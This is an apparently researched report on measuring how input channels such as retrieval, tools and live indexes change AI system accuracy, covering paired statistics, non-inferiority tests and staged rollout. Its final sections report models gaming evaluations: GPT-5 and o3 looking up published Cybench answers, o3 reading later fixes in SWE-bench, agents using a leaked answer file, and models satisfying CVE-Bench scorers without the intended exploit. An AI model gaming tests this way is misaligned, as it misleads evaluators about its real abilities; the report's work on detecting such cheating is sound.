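Damage accumulated in every model, but more slowly than forecast, possibly because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions. The team therefore repeated some pairs, and repeating an edit may do less new damage. The first result also predicted the ranking poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were nearly 16 points apart after 20.

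Most documents didn't decline as steadily as the averages suggest. Round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points accounted for over 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such loss. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly concludes that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

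A test that stopped after two edits would also have understated the harm from long documents and irrelevant context. Each extra 1,000 tokens of document length lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after 20. Removing irrelevant documents from the context window changed the scores of four GPT models by between −0.8 and +3.3 points after two edits, but raised them by 2.8 to 8.4 points after 20.

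In these main tests, the models had no tools and wrote out the edited files in full. Laban and colleagues then gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code. By the end, the models scored an average of 6 points lower with tools than without them, and the gap ranged from 2.7 points for GPT-5.2 to 9.1 for GPT-4.1. The average gap was already 4.8 points after two edits and grew little after that, although GPT-4.1's doubled.

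This result does not show that tools make document editing worse in general. The team acknowledges that its harness was basic, and all four models came from OpenAI. The team excluded edits that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where tools would have helped most. With tools, the models had two to five times as much input to process, and they usually rewrote files themselves instead of using code to change them.

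The overall damage figures also warrant some caution. Few users ask a model to undo its work ten times, and many would notice a badly damaged file. Results also varied by field, and 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly. Newer models may do much better, since OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, released about 16 months later.

### How many passages should a model get?

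In several tests, adding passages first raises accuracy and then lowers it, which would not happen if each passage contributed independently. *RAGalyst* (2025) gave Gemma3-4B between one and ten passages in three fields, and correctness usually peaked at three to five. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), the best number was three in one scientific field and five in another. *QE-RAG* (2025) reports the same rise and fall for questions with typos and other errors.

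Retrieving more passages makes a system less likely to miss the answer but more likely to include something misleading. In the fact-checking tests of *Worse than Zero-shot* (2025), the share of claims with at least one misleading document rose from 21.3% with one retrieved document to 44.8% with five, and accuracy was lower with five.

The best number of documents also depends on the retriever, which is another interaction. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three retrievers. With the paper's own retriever, models did best with one or two documents. With ColBERT, an established neural retriever, the best number was about three. With BM25, a keyword method and the weakest of the three, accuracy was still rising at five. The paper's explanation is that a good retriever usually ranks the right document first, so the others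 mostly add noise, but it leaves a proper test of this for later work.

Some questions need many passages. *AuthTrace* (2026) tests systems on questions about one author's collected writings, and some of these questions require evidence from several documents. Accuracy kept improving as the number of passages rose from 5 to 10 to 15, although a growing share of them was irrelevant.

The content of the passages matters as well as their number. Ross (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, used questions about invented facts so that models had to rely on the documents. Duplicates and paraphrases of a document brought no significant gain, but documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post, raised correctness by 17% to 47%. The order of the passages can also matter. With five passages, *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented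 Generation* (2025) got the best answers when the relevant ones came last and the worst when they were in the middle.

### Does a better retriever give better answers?

A better retriever does not always improve the whole system's answers, because the retriever may no longer be the weak point. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) reports a retriever that found the right text for over 95% of questions at its best settings. Retrieval raised answer accuracy from 36% to 59%. But if the 95% and 59% figures cover the same questions, the model had the right text and still answered wrongly on more than a third of them. Adding a second program to improve the order of the results brought accuracy to only 60%, a difference within the margin of error.

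It is also hard to say what makes one retriever better than another. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, scored retrievers on whether their passages contained evidence for the answer, not just text on the right subject. This changed which retriever came first in four of five test collections. But in four of the five, the overall reordering was no larger than random changes to the scoring could produce. Retrievers chosen by the new score led to better answers under one set of instructions to the model, but not under another.

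The team then used the same criterion to filter passages before the model received them. Human annotators confirmed that the filter mostly kept the useful ones. Two other models rated the resulting answers, which improved according to Qwen's ratings but showed essentially no improvement in Claude's. Ghosh and colleagues use the term "validity-composition problem" for the fact that evidence that a score is sound for one purpose doesn't show that it is sound for the next decision in the chain.

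### Where component scores do work

Retrieval scores can predict answers well when the rest of the system stays fixed and the score measures what the answer needs. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) combined 15 retrieval set-ups with several ways of writing a report, all using the same Llama model. Set-ups whose documents covered more of the required facts generally led to reports that covered more of them. The documents' coverage predicted the reports' coverage much better than the relevance of individual documents did.

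The link was weaker in pipelines that searched repeatedly, because the model could adjust its queries to make up for a poor retriever. Feedback can therefore reduce errors as well as spread them.

*AuthTrace* reports an even closer link, a correlation of 0.96 between how much of the needed evidence a system retrieved and how accurate its answers were. The share of retrieved passages that were useful had no reliable link with accuracy, so an operator has to know which retrieval score to use. Even a high correlation mainly helps with ranking retrievers, and doesn't predict how accurate a new combination of retriever, model and harness will be.

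Some correlations between component scores and answer quality may be misleading. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) reports a correlation of nearly 0.7 between one retrieval measure and human ratings of the answers. The paper describes this as suspiciously high and says the measure's ability to detect relevant documents is probably not the only reason.

Component tests also help find faults, even when they can't predict the final score. *AuditKIT* (2026) compares two retrievers on six questions. One retriever found 75% of the supporting paragraphs and the other 58%, but the model gave the same share of exactly correct answers with both. Moving the question from after the passages to before them changed the answer scores but not the retrieval scores, so the move must have affected how the model used the text. Six questions are far too few to rank the retrievers, but without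 separate scores we couldn't tell whether a change affected retrieval or the model's use of the text.

Wan and colleagues located a fault this way on a larger scale. They checked separately whether a model had made the right changes in the simulated services and whether it had reported the right answer. In 77% of the failed 20-subtask runs, after the same exclusions as before, every change was correct and only the final report was wrong. Nearly all of these failures came from two of the simulated environments, so a developer would gain more from examining the reporting step there than from improving the models' tool calls in general.

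Checks between the steps can also reveal a fault outside the models. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs from a public collection. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the model that coordinated the others, and the harness then issued a final answer that no model had written. The collection's labels listed a different agent as the cause of most of these failures.

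## How is the effect of a channel measured?

To measure a channel's effect, an operator has to run the system with and without it. Verification by measurement means running the complete system on sample tasks and checking the results against a stated requirement. The model's published score can't replace this because it is an estimate for a different input path, and no standard correction exists. For example, the water-chemistry simulator helped some models much more than others.

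Official guidance on testing language models is recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, government evaluators from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). Much of its advice applies to input channels, although they are not its specific subject.

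### Before the first run

A company that wants to connect its customer-service assistant to an archive of product manuals should first decide how much accuracy it is willing to lose in return for answers that cite a manual, say 5 percentage points. This limit should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. The company should write down the limit and its main measure before seeing any results. Otherwise it could try a dozen measures and report the one that looks best. The International Network considers such preregistration best practice, and recommends that evaluators approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start working with the model.

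The company then holds the model constant, including its exact version, reasoning effort and provider. Providers can offer the same model with different context lengths, or with weights stored less precisely to save memory. The company can check its setup by running the model without the channel on a benchmark that has a published score. If the result is much lower than that score, something other than the archive is wrong.

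Every condition should use the same tasks, so that easier questions can't explain a better score. The company also needs separate tasks for adjusting its prompts, because a prompt tuned on the test questions will look better than it is. The International Network suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. At that rate, a final test with 500 tasks would require at least 1,667 in total, more than many operators have. The Network's guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and 100 tuning tasks may well be enough for a simple prompt. Putting equal effort into the prompts with and without the channel is more important, because otherwise the difference in scores may come from the prompt writing.

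Web access creates another problem, because the model might find the test's answers online. Keeping the tasks private avoids this, and reading the run records can reveal when it has happened.

### Adding one element at a time

With the model and tasks fixed, the company can build up to the full channel in stages. These are invented results for the archive.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
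| No search | 80% |
| Search instructions in the prompt, but no tool | 80% |
| No-op search, which never finds anything | 77% |
| Real search | 76% |
| Ideal search, which returns a passage chosen by a person | 89% |

The second condition tests whether the prompt's wording causes the loss, and here it doesn't. The no-op search tests whether the model loses accuracy just from having and calling a search tool. Three of the four lost points appear at this stage, before the model has received any passages. The ideal search shows that the model can use the right passage when it gets one, so the company should try improving the search before considering a new model. If the ideal search had also scored 77%, a better search engine would not have helped.

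The no-op channel's reply should look ordinary, such as "no matching documents", and the prompt must allow the model to answer without the tool. The calculator study described earlier didn't allow this, which probably made the harm from calling the tool look too large. If the harness always pastes in passages, the nearest equivalent to a no-op is unrelated text of the same length, which tests whether the extra length alone does harm. The ideal channel should supply evidence and not the finished answer, since almost any model will improve if given the answer.

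To compare two ways of delivering passages, the company should save the passages and use the same copies for both. Otherwise the search engine might return different results, or someone might edit a page between runs. Nawal and colleagues did this in their comparison of pasted and fetched web pages. They also wrote their own software to run the models, because ready-made agent frameworks add their own prompts. Tests with saved passages measure the effect of delivery, but the quality of the live search has to be tested separately.

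Chance and timing can also produce a difference. A model may answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because providers process requests in batches. Providers can change their settings without notice. If the company runs all the tests without search on Monday and all the tests with search on Friday, a change made between those days could look like an effect of the archive, so the company should alternate between the two conditions.

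The exact wording of an instruction can also affect the results. Rodríguez and colleagues wrote three versions of the instruction for each condition and averaged across them, so that one phrase alone couldn't account for the drop in refusals.

### Scoring every condition in the same way

A comparison is unreliable if the scoring method changes along with the channel. The Leuven study of refusals has this scoring confound because it switched from a judge model to a program that checks for tool calls when it added the tools. Some of the change measured at that step could come from the scoring.

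Using the program in every condition wouldn't have solved this, because it counts tool calls and a model without tools can't make any. The program also apparently misses harmful text, so it probably overcounts refusals more in the two tool conditions that asked for prose than in the last one, which asked for a tool call. Part of the measured drop in refusals between those conditions may therefore be an artefact, even though they used the same scoring rule.

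A better scorer would apply one definition of harm to the full record of each run, both text and tool calls. Researchers should also report attempted calls and harmful text separately, because an operator may be able to block the calls.

The tool-use tax study has a smaller problem of this kind. On HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues required Qwen3-4B's answer to match the reference exactly, but accepted answers from the other two models if they contained it. Each model's scores with and without tools are still comparable because its scoring rule didn't change, but comparisons between models are doubtful. For instance, Qwen3-4B's larger loss from the function-calling format may come partly from correct answers being marked wrong because they contained extra words.

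If a model does the scoring, people should check a sample of its decisions. In the web-page study, GPT-4o scored all the conditions, and two people rescored 400 of the outputs. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human scores was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.79 between the two people. The team found no tendency for GPT-4o to score too high or too low.

Random scoring errors usually make an effect look smaller. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct answers and wrongly passes 5% of incorrect ones in both conditions, a true difference of 4 points will measure about 3.6. Errors that differ between conditions are worse, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. For instance, a judge that scores longer answers higher would favour a channel that makes answers longer. The company should check a sample of the judge's scores from each condition.

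A measurement of a channel's effect should also include every run. A run in which the assistant times out while searching counts as a failure, and a run in which it never searches still counts because that is part of what happens when the tool is attached. If either kind were dropped, the result would no longer measure the effect of attaching the tool.

### A paired calculation

The company runs 500 tasks once without the archive and once with it. The assistant gets 400 right without it and 380 with it. Because the tasks are the same, the company can also count how many results changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

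| | Right with archive | Wrong with archive |
|---|---|---|
| Right without archive | 360 | 40 |
| Wrong without archive | 20 | 80 |

The channel effect is (20 − 40) / 500, or −4 points. The 440 tasks with the same result both times don't affect it. If the archive made no difference on average, the 60 tasks that changed should have split about evenly between gains and losses, apart from chance. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

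McNemar's statistic = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 ≈ 6.67

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one of 6.67 or more only about 1% of the time. So the loss is probably real. To estimate its size, the company needs a standard error:

standard error = √(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.0154

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of −4 points, from about −7.0 to −1.0.

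Now suppose an analyst sees only the totals, 400 and 380, and treats them as results from two unrelated sets of tasks:

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 500) ≈ 0.0262

The unpaired calculation gives an interval from about −9.1 to +1.1, which includes zero, so the analyst would report no significant difference and miss the loss. This calculation is less precise because it allows for one set of tasks being harder than the other, which can't happen when the tasks are identical. To match the precision of the paired calculation with unrelated sets, the company would need about 1,450 tasks in each.

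Comparing separate error bars has the same weakness. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives a hypothetical example in which two models score 83 and 87 on 100 questions. It concludes that there may be no reason to prefer one, because their intervals overlap. That is right for this example, since even a paired test couldn't establish a 4-point difference with only 100 questions. But the same reasoning would miss the company's loss, which the paired test detects even though the two intervals, 76.5% to 83.5% and 72.3% to 79.7%, overlap.

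### How often to repeat each task

The archive may not have caused all 40 of the newly wrong answers. Some answers would change even if the company ran the assistant twice without the archive. If 15 tasks went from right to wrong between those two runs and 15 went from wrong to right, about half of the 60 changes in the main test might be noise. McNemar's test would still be valid, because random changes go in both directions equally often.

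Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because two systems with the same accuracy can behave very differently. One may always fail on the same tasks, which someone can then fix or avoid, while the other may fail on different tasks each time. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models. According to the comment, NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

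Whether to repeat tasks or add new ones depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants the average effect and can do 2,500 runs per condition, running 2,500 different tasks once each will give a more precise estimate than running 500 tasks five times each. If it wants to know whether a customer who asks twice will get the same answer, it has to repeat tasks. Repeats also help when there are no more good tasks to add.

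With five runs per task, the company should work out each task's success rate in both conditions, take the difference, and calculate the interval from the 500 differences. Treating the results as 2,500 independent tasks would make the interval too narrow. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 describes a more elaborate method that also estimates each question's difficulty. The method often measured the uncertainty more precisely than existing methods on results from 22 models and three benchmarks.

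### No significant difference is not a pass

If the company had tested the assistant on only 50 tasks and got the same proportions, with 40 right without the archive and 38 with it, the difference would not be significant, but the interval would run from roughly −13.5 to +5.5 points. The archive could be lowering the assistant's score by 13 points, and the test would be too small to detect it. Counting "no significant difference" as a pass would therefore make smaller tests easier to pass.

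In a non-inferiority test, the company starts by assuming that the loss is at least as large as the tolerance, and accepts the channel only if the data rule this out. With a tolerance of 5 points, the whole 95% interval has to lie above −5 points. If the true loss were exactly 5 points, the archive would pass only about 2.5% of the time.

| Tasks | Right without channel | Right with channel | 95% interval, in points | Significant difference? | Loss shown to be under 5 points? |
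|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 38 | −13.5 to +5.5 | No | No |
| 500 | 400 | 380 | −7.0 to −1.0 | Yes | No |
| 500 | 400 | 398 | −2.9 to +2.1 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 7,600 | −4.7 to −3.3 | Yes | Yes |

(The third row assumes 21 tasks right only without the channel and 19 right only with it. The first and last keep the proportions of the main example.)

In the last row, the channel clearly makes the system worse, but by no more than the company agreed to accept. The second row is the company's actual test. The loss there may or may not be under 5 points, so the archive hasn't passed. The company can test more tasks, improve the search or give up on the archive, but it shouldn't raise the tolerance to 8 points after seeing the result.

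The sample size depends on the tolerance and on *d*, the share of tasks whose result changes. If the channel truly has no effect, the number of tasks needed for a 90% chance of passing is roughly

n = 10.5 × d / tolerance²

With 12% of results changing, as in the main example, a 5-point tolerance needs about 500 tasks and a 2-point tolerance about 3,150.

Sometimes the specification sets a minimum score instead of a permitted loss. If a contract requires 75% accuracy, the company should check whether the whole interval for the score with the archive lies above 75%. Here the interval starts at 72.3%, so a measured score of 76% isn't enough.

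Losses within the tolerance can add up. If the company adds three channels in turn, and each lowers the score by 4 points compared with the version before it, every channel might pass while the system loses 12 points. The company should therefore also compare each new version with the original.

### When no failures occur

Averages are not much use for rare, serious failures, such as sending one customer's records to another. Suppose the company runs the assistant 300 times and this never happens. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with the result. The general version is called the rule of three:

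upper 95% bound with no failures in n independent runs ≈ 3 / n

For an assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day, a rate of 1% would mean 100 leaks a day. The company would need 3,000 runs without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%. One failure in the original 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The runs have to be independent. If the company repeats 10 requests 30 times each, it has 300 runs but only 10 distinct requests. If some requests always cause a leak and others never do, the test is little better than 10 runs, which give an upper bound of about 26% on the leak rate. The runs also have to resemble real use. A test with no leaks on ordinary requests gives no upper bound on how often the assistant would fail against someone who keeps rewording a request until it works.

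### What to record

Another team can use a channel measurement only if it knows what was attached. The table lists what the company should record and whether the International Network's guide includes each item.

| Part of the system | What to record | In the guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on | Yes |
| Scoring | Rules, judge model, its instructions, and human checks | Yes |
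| Results | Full logs, number of runs, and uncertainty | Yes |
| Harness | Version, step limits, and how it shortens long inputs | Partly, as code version and settings |
| Tools | The full schemas, as the model received them | Only through the logs |
| Retrieval | Index date, search program, and length and number of passages | No |
| Sensor | Device, software version, exposure, compression and resizing | No |

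The gaps are understandable, since the guide leaves tests of tool-using agents to other documents. Complete logs of the model's input would preserve the schemas and retrieved passages, but they wouldn't normally include the age of the index or the camera's shutter speed. The index date matters when the correct answer changes over time. ISED gives the example of asking who is currently prime minister of Canada. A system with last year's index might get that wrong however good the model is.

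EvalEval, which collects evaluation results in a common format, asks contributors to report the harness version and how the harness handles context. ISED advises evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer and to withhold details that would help attackers. A public report on refusals can therefore describe the harmful requests without printing them.

NIST's AI 800-2 draft is meant to cover agent systems as well as models. Princeton's comment on the draft quotes its advice to consider reporting results for each test item alongside the averages, and supports the draft's proposal that evaluators release transcripts. The comment also quotes a warning that the usual statistical analysis may not account for "prompt format or task environmental conditions", both of which a channel can change.

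In August, NIST released a second draft of its framework for assessing complete AI systems, which it announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The framework sets out four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. It is deliberately general, so a company would still have to decide to record details such as index dates and exposure settings.

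## How can a system be tested through its real input path?

A measured channel effect applies only to the inputs tested. A company that tests its assistant on saved passages won't learn what happens when someone deletes a document, and a test on clean photographs doesn't measure the effect of a dirty lens. The table shows six common ways of supplying inputs, roughly from least to most realistic.

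| Method | Where the input comes from | What the output can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Software written for the test | The simulation |
| Replay | Recordings of real inputs | Nothing |
| Staging copy | A second copy of the working system | The copy |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real sensors or electronics, given controlled scenes | The test rig or test vehicle |
| Shadow operation | Live inputs | Nothing, because nobody uses the output |
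| Limited release | Live inputs | A small group of real users |

### Simulated tools and recordings

A developer can simulate tools by writing stand-ins for the real ones and resetting them before each run. In τ-Bench Airline, for example, a model works as an airline's customer-service agent with simulated bookings, while a second model plays the customer. The developer can run thousands of tests from identical conditions at little cost and without affecting real passengers. These tests catch wrong tool calls and violations of company rules, but they miss problems the developer didn't think to simulate, such as a tool that takes a minute to reply.

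A simulation can also have faults. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined records from τ-Bench Airline and found mistakes by the simulated customer and tasks with errors or ambiguities. They estimate that faulty tasks understated the ability of leading agents by nearly 50% on pass^5, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Requiring five successes makes the measure very sensitive to such faults. If the simulated customer spoiled one attempt in ten at random, even a perfect agent would pass only about 59% of tasks (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

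A replay test uses recordings of real inputs, such as saved web pages or camera pictures. Every version of the system gets exactly the same input, so it's easy to check whether an update has broken something. But a recording can go out of date, as the saved Celsius readings in the greenhouse example did. It also doesn't change in response to what the system does. If a driving model steers left, the next recorded picture still shows the road from the original driver's position.

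In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 disturbances, such as fog, sensor noise and compression, to a 128-second recording, and then tried most of them on a Volkswagen Passat driving along a street at 20 km/h. One of the two systems they tested was a small network that steers from camera images. These are its results for four disturbances. The error is the mean squared change in steering, averaged over five strengths of each disturbance.

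| Disturbance | Error on the recording | On the road, at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Steering too erratic to start |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Oversteered |
| High-pass filter, which removes smooth areas | 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |

The worst disturbances did stand out on the recording. The team road-tested six whose recorded error was above 1.0, and all six made the car fail at some strength. But so did 9 of the 30 with smaller errors. Road-testing only the disturbances that looked serious on the recording would have missed most of those that caused failures.

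Small steering errors can build up on the road because each one changes the next picture. The car's other system, which detects obstacles with a laser scanner (LiDAR), also behaved differently on the road than in the recording. Randomly removing laser points reduced its detections by 26% in the recording, yet the car finished the route. A type of noise that reduced detections by less than 6% led to a collision. The team noticed that vehicles briefly vanished and reappeared between scans, which an average detection rate doesn't capture.

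The 119 drives, all on the same street, amount to about one per setting, so any single result could be due to chance. More repeats would have taken a lot of time, since these drives and 30 others already took over 48 hours, spread over several months.

### Staging copies and test benches

A staging copy is a second copy of the working system, with its own accounts and database. It runs the real software, so testers can find failed logins, missing permissions and tools that interfere with each other. If the copy deletes the wrong records, the working system's records are unaffected. Similarly, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can break into computer networks.

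Tests on a staging copy miss problems that depend on how the original differs from the copy. The copy usually has fewer documents, tidier data and no other users. Someone also has to build it, update it whenever the original changes, and check what it can reach outside the test environment.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real sensors or electronics process a controlled scene. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran a limited version before their road tests, playing the recording through the car's own computers to see whether their disturbance software could keep up. The car receives 30 pictures and 5 laser scans a second, which allows 33 milliseconds per picture and 200 per scan. One snow simulation needed about 35 seconds per scan, so it could only be used offline. Pitchai Muthu mentions another fault that may appear only on the device, in which software silently moves a model from a fast chip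 to the slower main processor, so its answers might be the same but would arrive late.

In a fuller version, the tester points a real camera at a controlled scene, as in the studies with five phones and with printed photographs. This catches lens, exposure and compression problems at moderate cost, but the result may depend on the set-up, as it did when the ranking of two exposure methods reversed.

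The hardware can also be a whole vehicle. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a platform that puts three real vehicles on a track while a simulation reconstructs the scene and can add virtual traffic. The track and the simulation can't be matched frame by frame, so the testers have to repeat each run. They also calculated their perception scores in the simulation instead of checking them against the real vehicles.

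Cost limits physical testing. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports 9,726 simulated scenarios in its first set of experiments but only a limited number of physical vehicle tests, which helped calibrate the simulation. The review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) describes another check, in which researchers reconstruct real crashes in simulation and compare them with the original accidents.

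### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the system receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. In medicine this is called a silent trial. The model stays fixed, clinicians can't see its predictions, and researchers later compare them with what happened. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries.

At Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, a model predicted at admission how long each heart patient would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial of the model covering 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how another British team first ran a chest X-ray system in shadow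 mode, then used the results to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents.

A shadow test can reveal incompatible data, delays and other technical faults. It also covers the real mix of cases and variation between machines, which older training data may lack, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. It can't measure how the output affects people. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can't directly establish whether a system reduces pathologists' workload, because they never see its results.

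Shadow operation suits systems that give a single answer. An agent that takes several actions is harder to test this way, because the operator has to block its first email or booking, so the reply that its next steps depend on never comes. The operator can let the agent read live data and send it simulated replies, but the later steps are then only as realistic as those replies.

The main drawbacks of silent trials are the time and grading they require. Even if no serious failure had occurred in 1,052 admissions, the rule of three would only put the rate of such failures below about 0.3%. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy AI, also found that methods for silent trials vary, with no agreed standard.

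### Limited release

In a limited release, or pilot, a small group uses the system for real tasks while the operator watches for problems and can switch it off. Before launching Opus 4.6, Anthropic gathered evidence from pilot use by its own staff and by outside users who opted in. A pilot can show how people phrase requests, whether they check the answers, and whether the system saves them work.

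It can still miss rare failures, and volunteers may be more skilled or more forgiving than later users. Users also report only the errors they notice. The most serious drawback is that errors now affect real people.

The operator should keep monitoring the system after its full release. For software that analyses brain scans, *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends watching for new scanners, changes in the patient population, poor results in subgroups, and failures. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire their models, so it is hard to say how well such monitoring works in practice.

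### A worked case: from fixed documents to a live index

Suppose a company's assistant answers staff questions about internal rules, such as hotel expense limits. Using 2,000 documents copied in March, it answered 84% of 500 test questions correctly. The company now wants to connect it to the live index, which holds 30,000 documents and updates every hour. The figures are invented, but the approach follows Pitchai Muthu's advice for industrial devices, which is that a team must produce evidence at each of several gates before starting the next stage.

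| Stage | What the company does | Pass criteria, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Saves a copy of the live index and asks the same questions with the old documents and with the copy | The whole 95% interval for the change in accuracy lies above −5 points |
| Staging | Adds, edits and deletes marked documents in a test index with the real update and permission software | Changes reach the answers within two hours, and no restricted text appears in 3,000 varied attempts |
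| Shadow | Runs the assistant on four weeks of real questions, hides the answers, and has specialists grade 600 of them | The whole 95% interval for accuracy lies above 80%, and 99% of answers take under 10 seconds |
| Limited release | Gives access to a random 5% of staff for four weeks | No restricted text appears, and these staff contact the help desk no more often than others |

In the replay stage, the company uses only questions whose correct answers have stayed the same since March. Accuracy falls from 84% to 78%. Of the 500 results, 50 change from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The interval for the change in accuracy is about −9.2 to −2.8 points, so the live index fails.

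The failed answers show that the live index contains drafts and old versions, which often rank above the current rules. The company excludes them and repeats the test with 500 new questions, because it used the first set to fix the system. Accuracy is now 84% with the old documents and 83% with the live copy. With 25 losses and 20 gains, the interval for the difference is −3.6 to +1.6 points, and the index passes.

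The staging test finds a fault that the replay couldn't. A deleted document leaves the index within an hour, but the harness stores passages for a day and keeps using them. The company shortens that storage time to 30 minutes and tests again. Restricted text appears in none of the 3,000 attempts, so it would probably appear in fewer than 0.1% of similar attempts.

In shadow operation, real questions are shorter than the test questions, and many mention "the new policy" without naming it. The specialists mark 504 of 600 answers correct, or 84%, with an interval of 81.1% to 86.9%, so the assistant passes and the company starts the limited release.

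The company should also decide in advance which events require another test.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, search program or passage length | Replay, then one week of shadow operation |
| Change to permissions or update software | Staging |
| New file type, or a 10% growth in the index | Replay with a new copy |
| More than 10% of real questions on a subject outside the test set | Replay with new questions, then shadow operation |
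| Restricted text in any answer | Switch off the assistant, then repeat staging |
| Three months without any of these | Replay with fresh questions |

The last row is there because some changes come without notice. For instance, the study of MCP servers found that suppliers often alter tools after release.

A live index can also corrupt the test. If the hotel limit rises from £120 to £140 during the shadow test, an old answer key will mark the correct answer wrong. With 15 outdated entries in a set of 500, even a perfect assistant would score 97%. A live index can also inflate the score. If the specialists save their model answers in a shared folder, the index may pick up the file, and the assistant will then retrieve the test answers.

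To tell these problems apart, the company should save the passages behind each answer and keep dated copies of the index. If the score drops in June, the company can test the June system with the May index. If the score returns to its May level, the documents or the answer key probably caused the drop. If it stays low, the company should look at the model or the software.

### Finding the answers online

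The open web is a much larger live index, and it contains the answers to many public benchmarks. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on a search of old test records at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre within NIST. They define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has built it. Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or intending to deceive anyone.

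Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, and people have published solutions to many of them. CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up its answer or a walkthrough, and one in which o3 did the same. In SWE-bench Verified, models have to fix old bugs in public software, and later versions of that software contain the fixes. In two of 498 tasks, o3 found the newer code and read the solution.

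These cases made up at least 0.3% of the Cybench runs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench runs, so they hardly changed the scores. The effect can be larger elsewhere. CAISI's *Background* cites tests by the evaluation company Scale AI. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance in those tests by about 15%. CAISI's summary doesn't specify whether the drop was measured on all questions or only those with answers on the site. A blocked site may also contain useful information besides answers.

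A customer would be pleased if an assistant found a published fix for a bug. But SWE-bench is meant to measure whether a model can repair software that nobody has fixed yet, and finding a published fix is no evidence of that.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes several remedies for cheating. Coding tests now run offline. Cybersecurity tests let models install software packages and visit a short list of approved sites, because CAISI had seen models use the web legitimately to read documentation. CAISI also rewrote its rules because some were missing and others were too strict. One rule had banned any research into a software flaw, including reading the program's source code, which human experts normally do.

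Removing web access doesn't prevent every leak. CAISI once left a Cybench answer in a configuration file, and agents found it. Models can also exploit weak scoring without the web. In at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version of another benchmark, CVE-Bench, models satisfied the automatic scorer without using the software flaw the task was about.

### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic corrected some of its scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, an improved detector flagged three more unintended solutions by Opus 4.6 working alone. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and Opus still got 8 of the 11 right. In the same test, Sonnet 4.6 got only 5 of the 11 flagged questions right on the second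 attempt.

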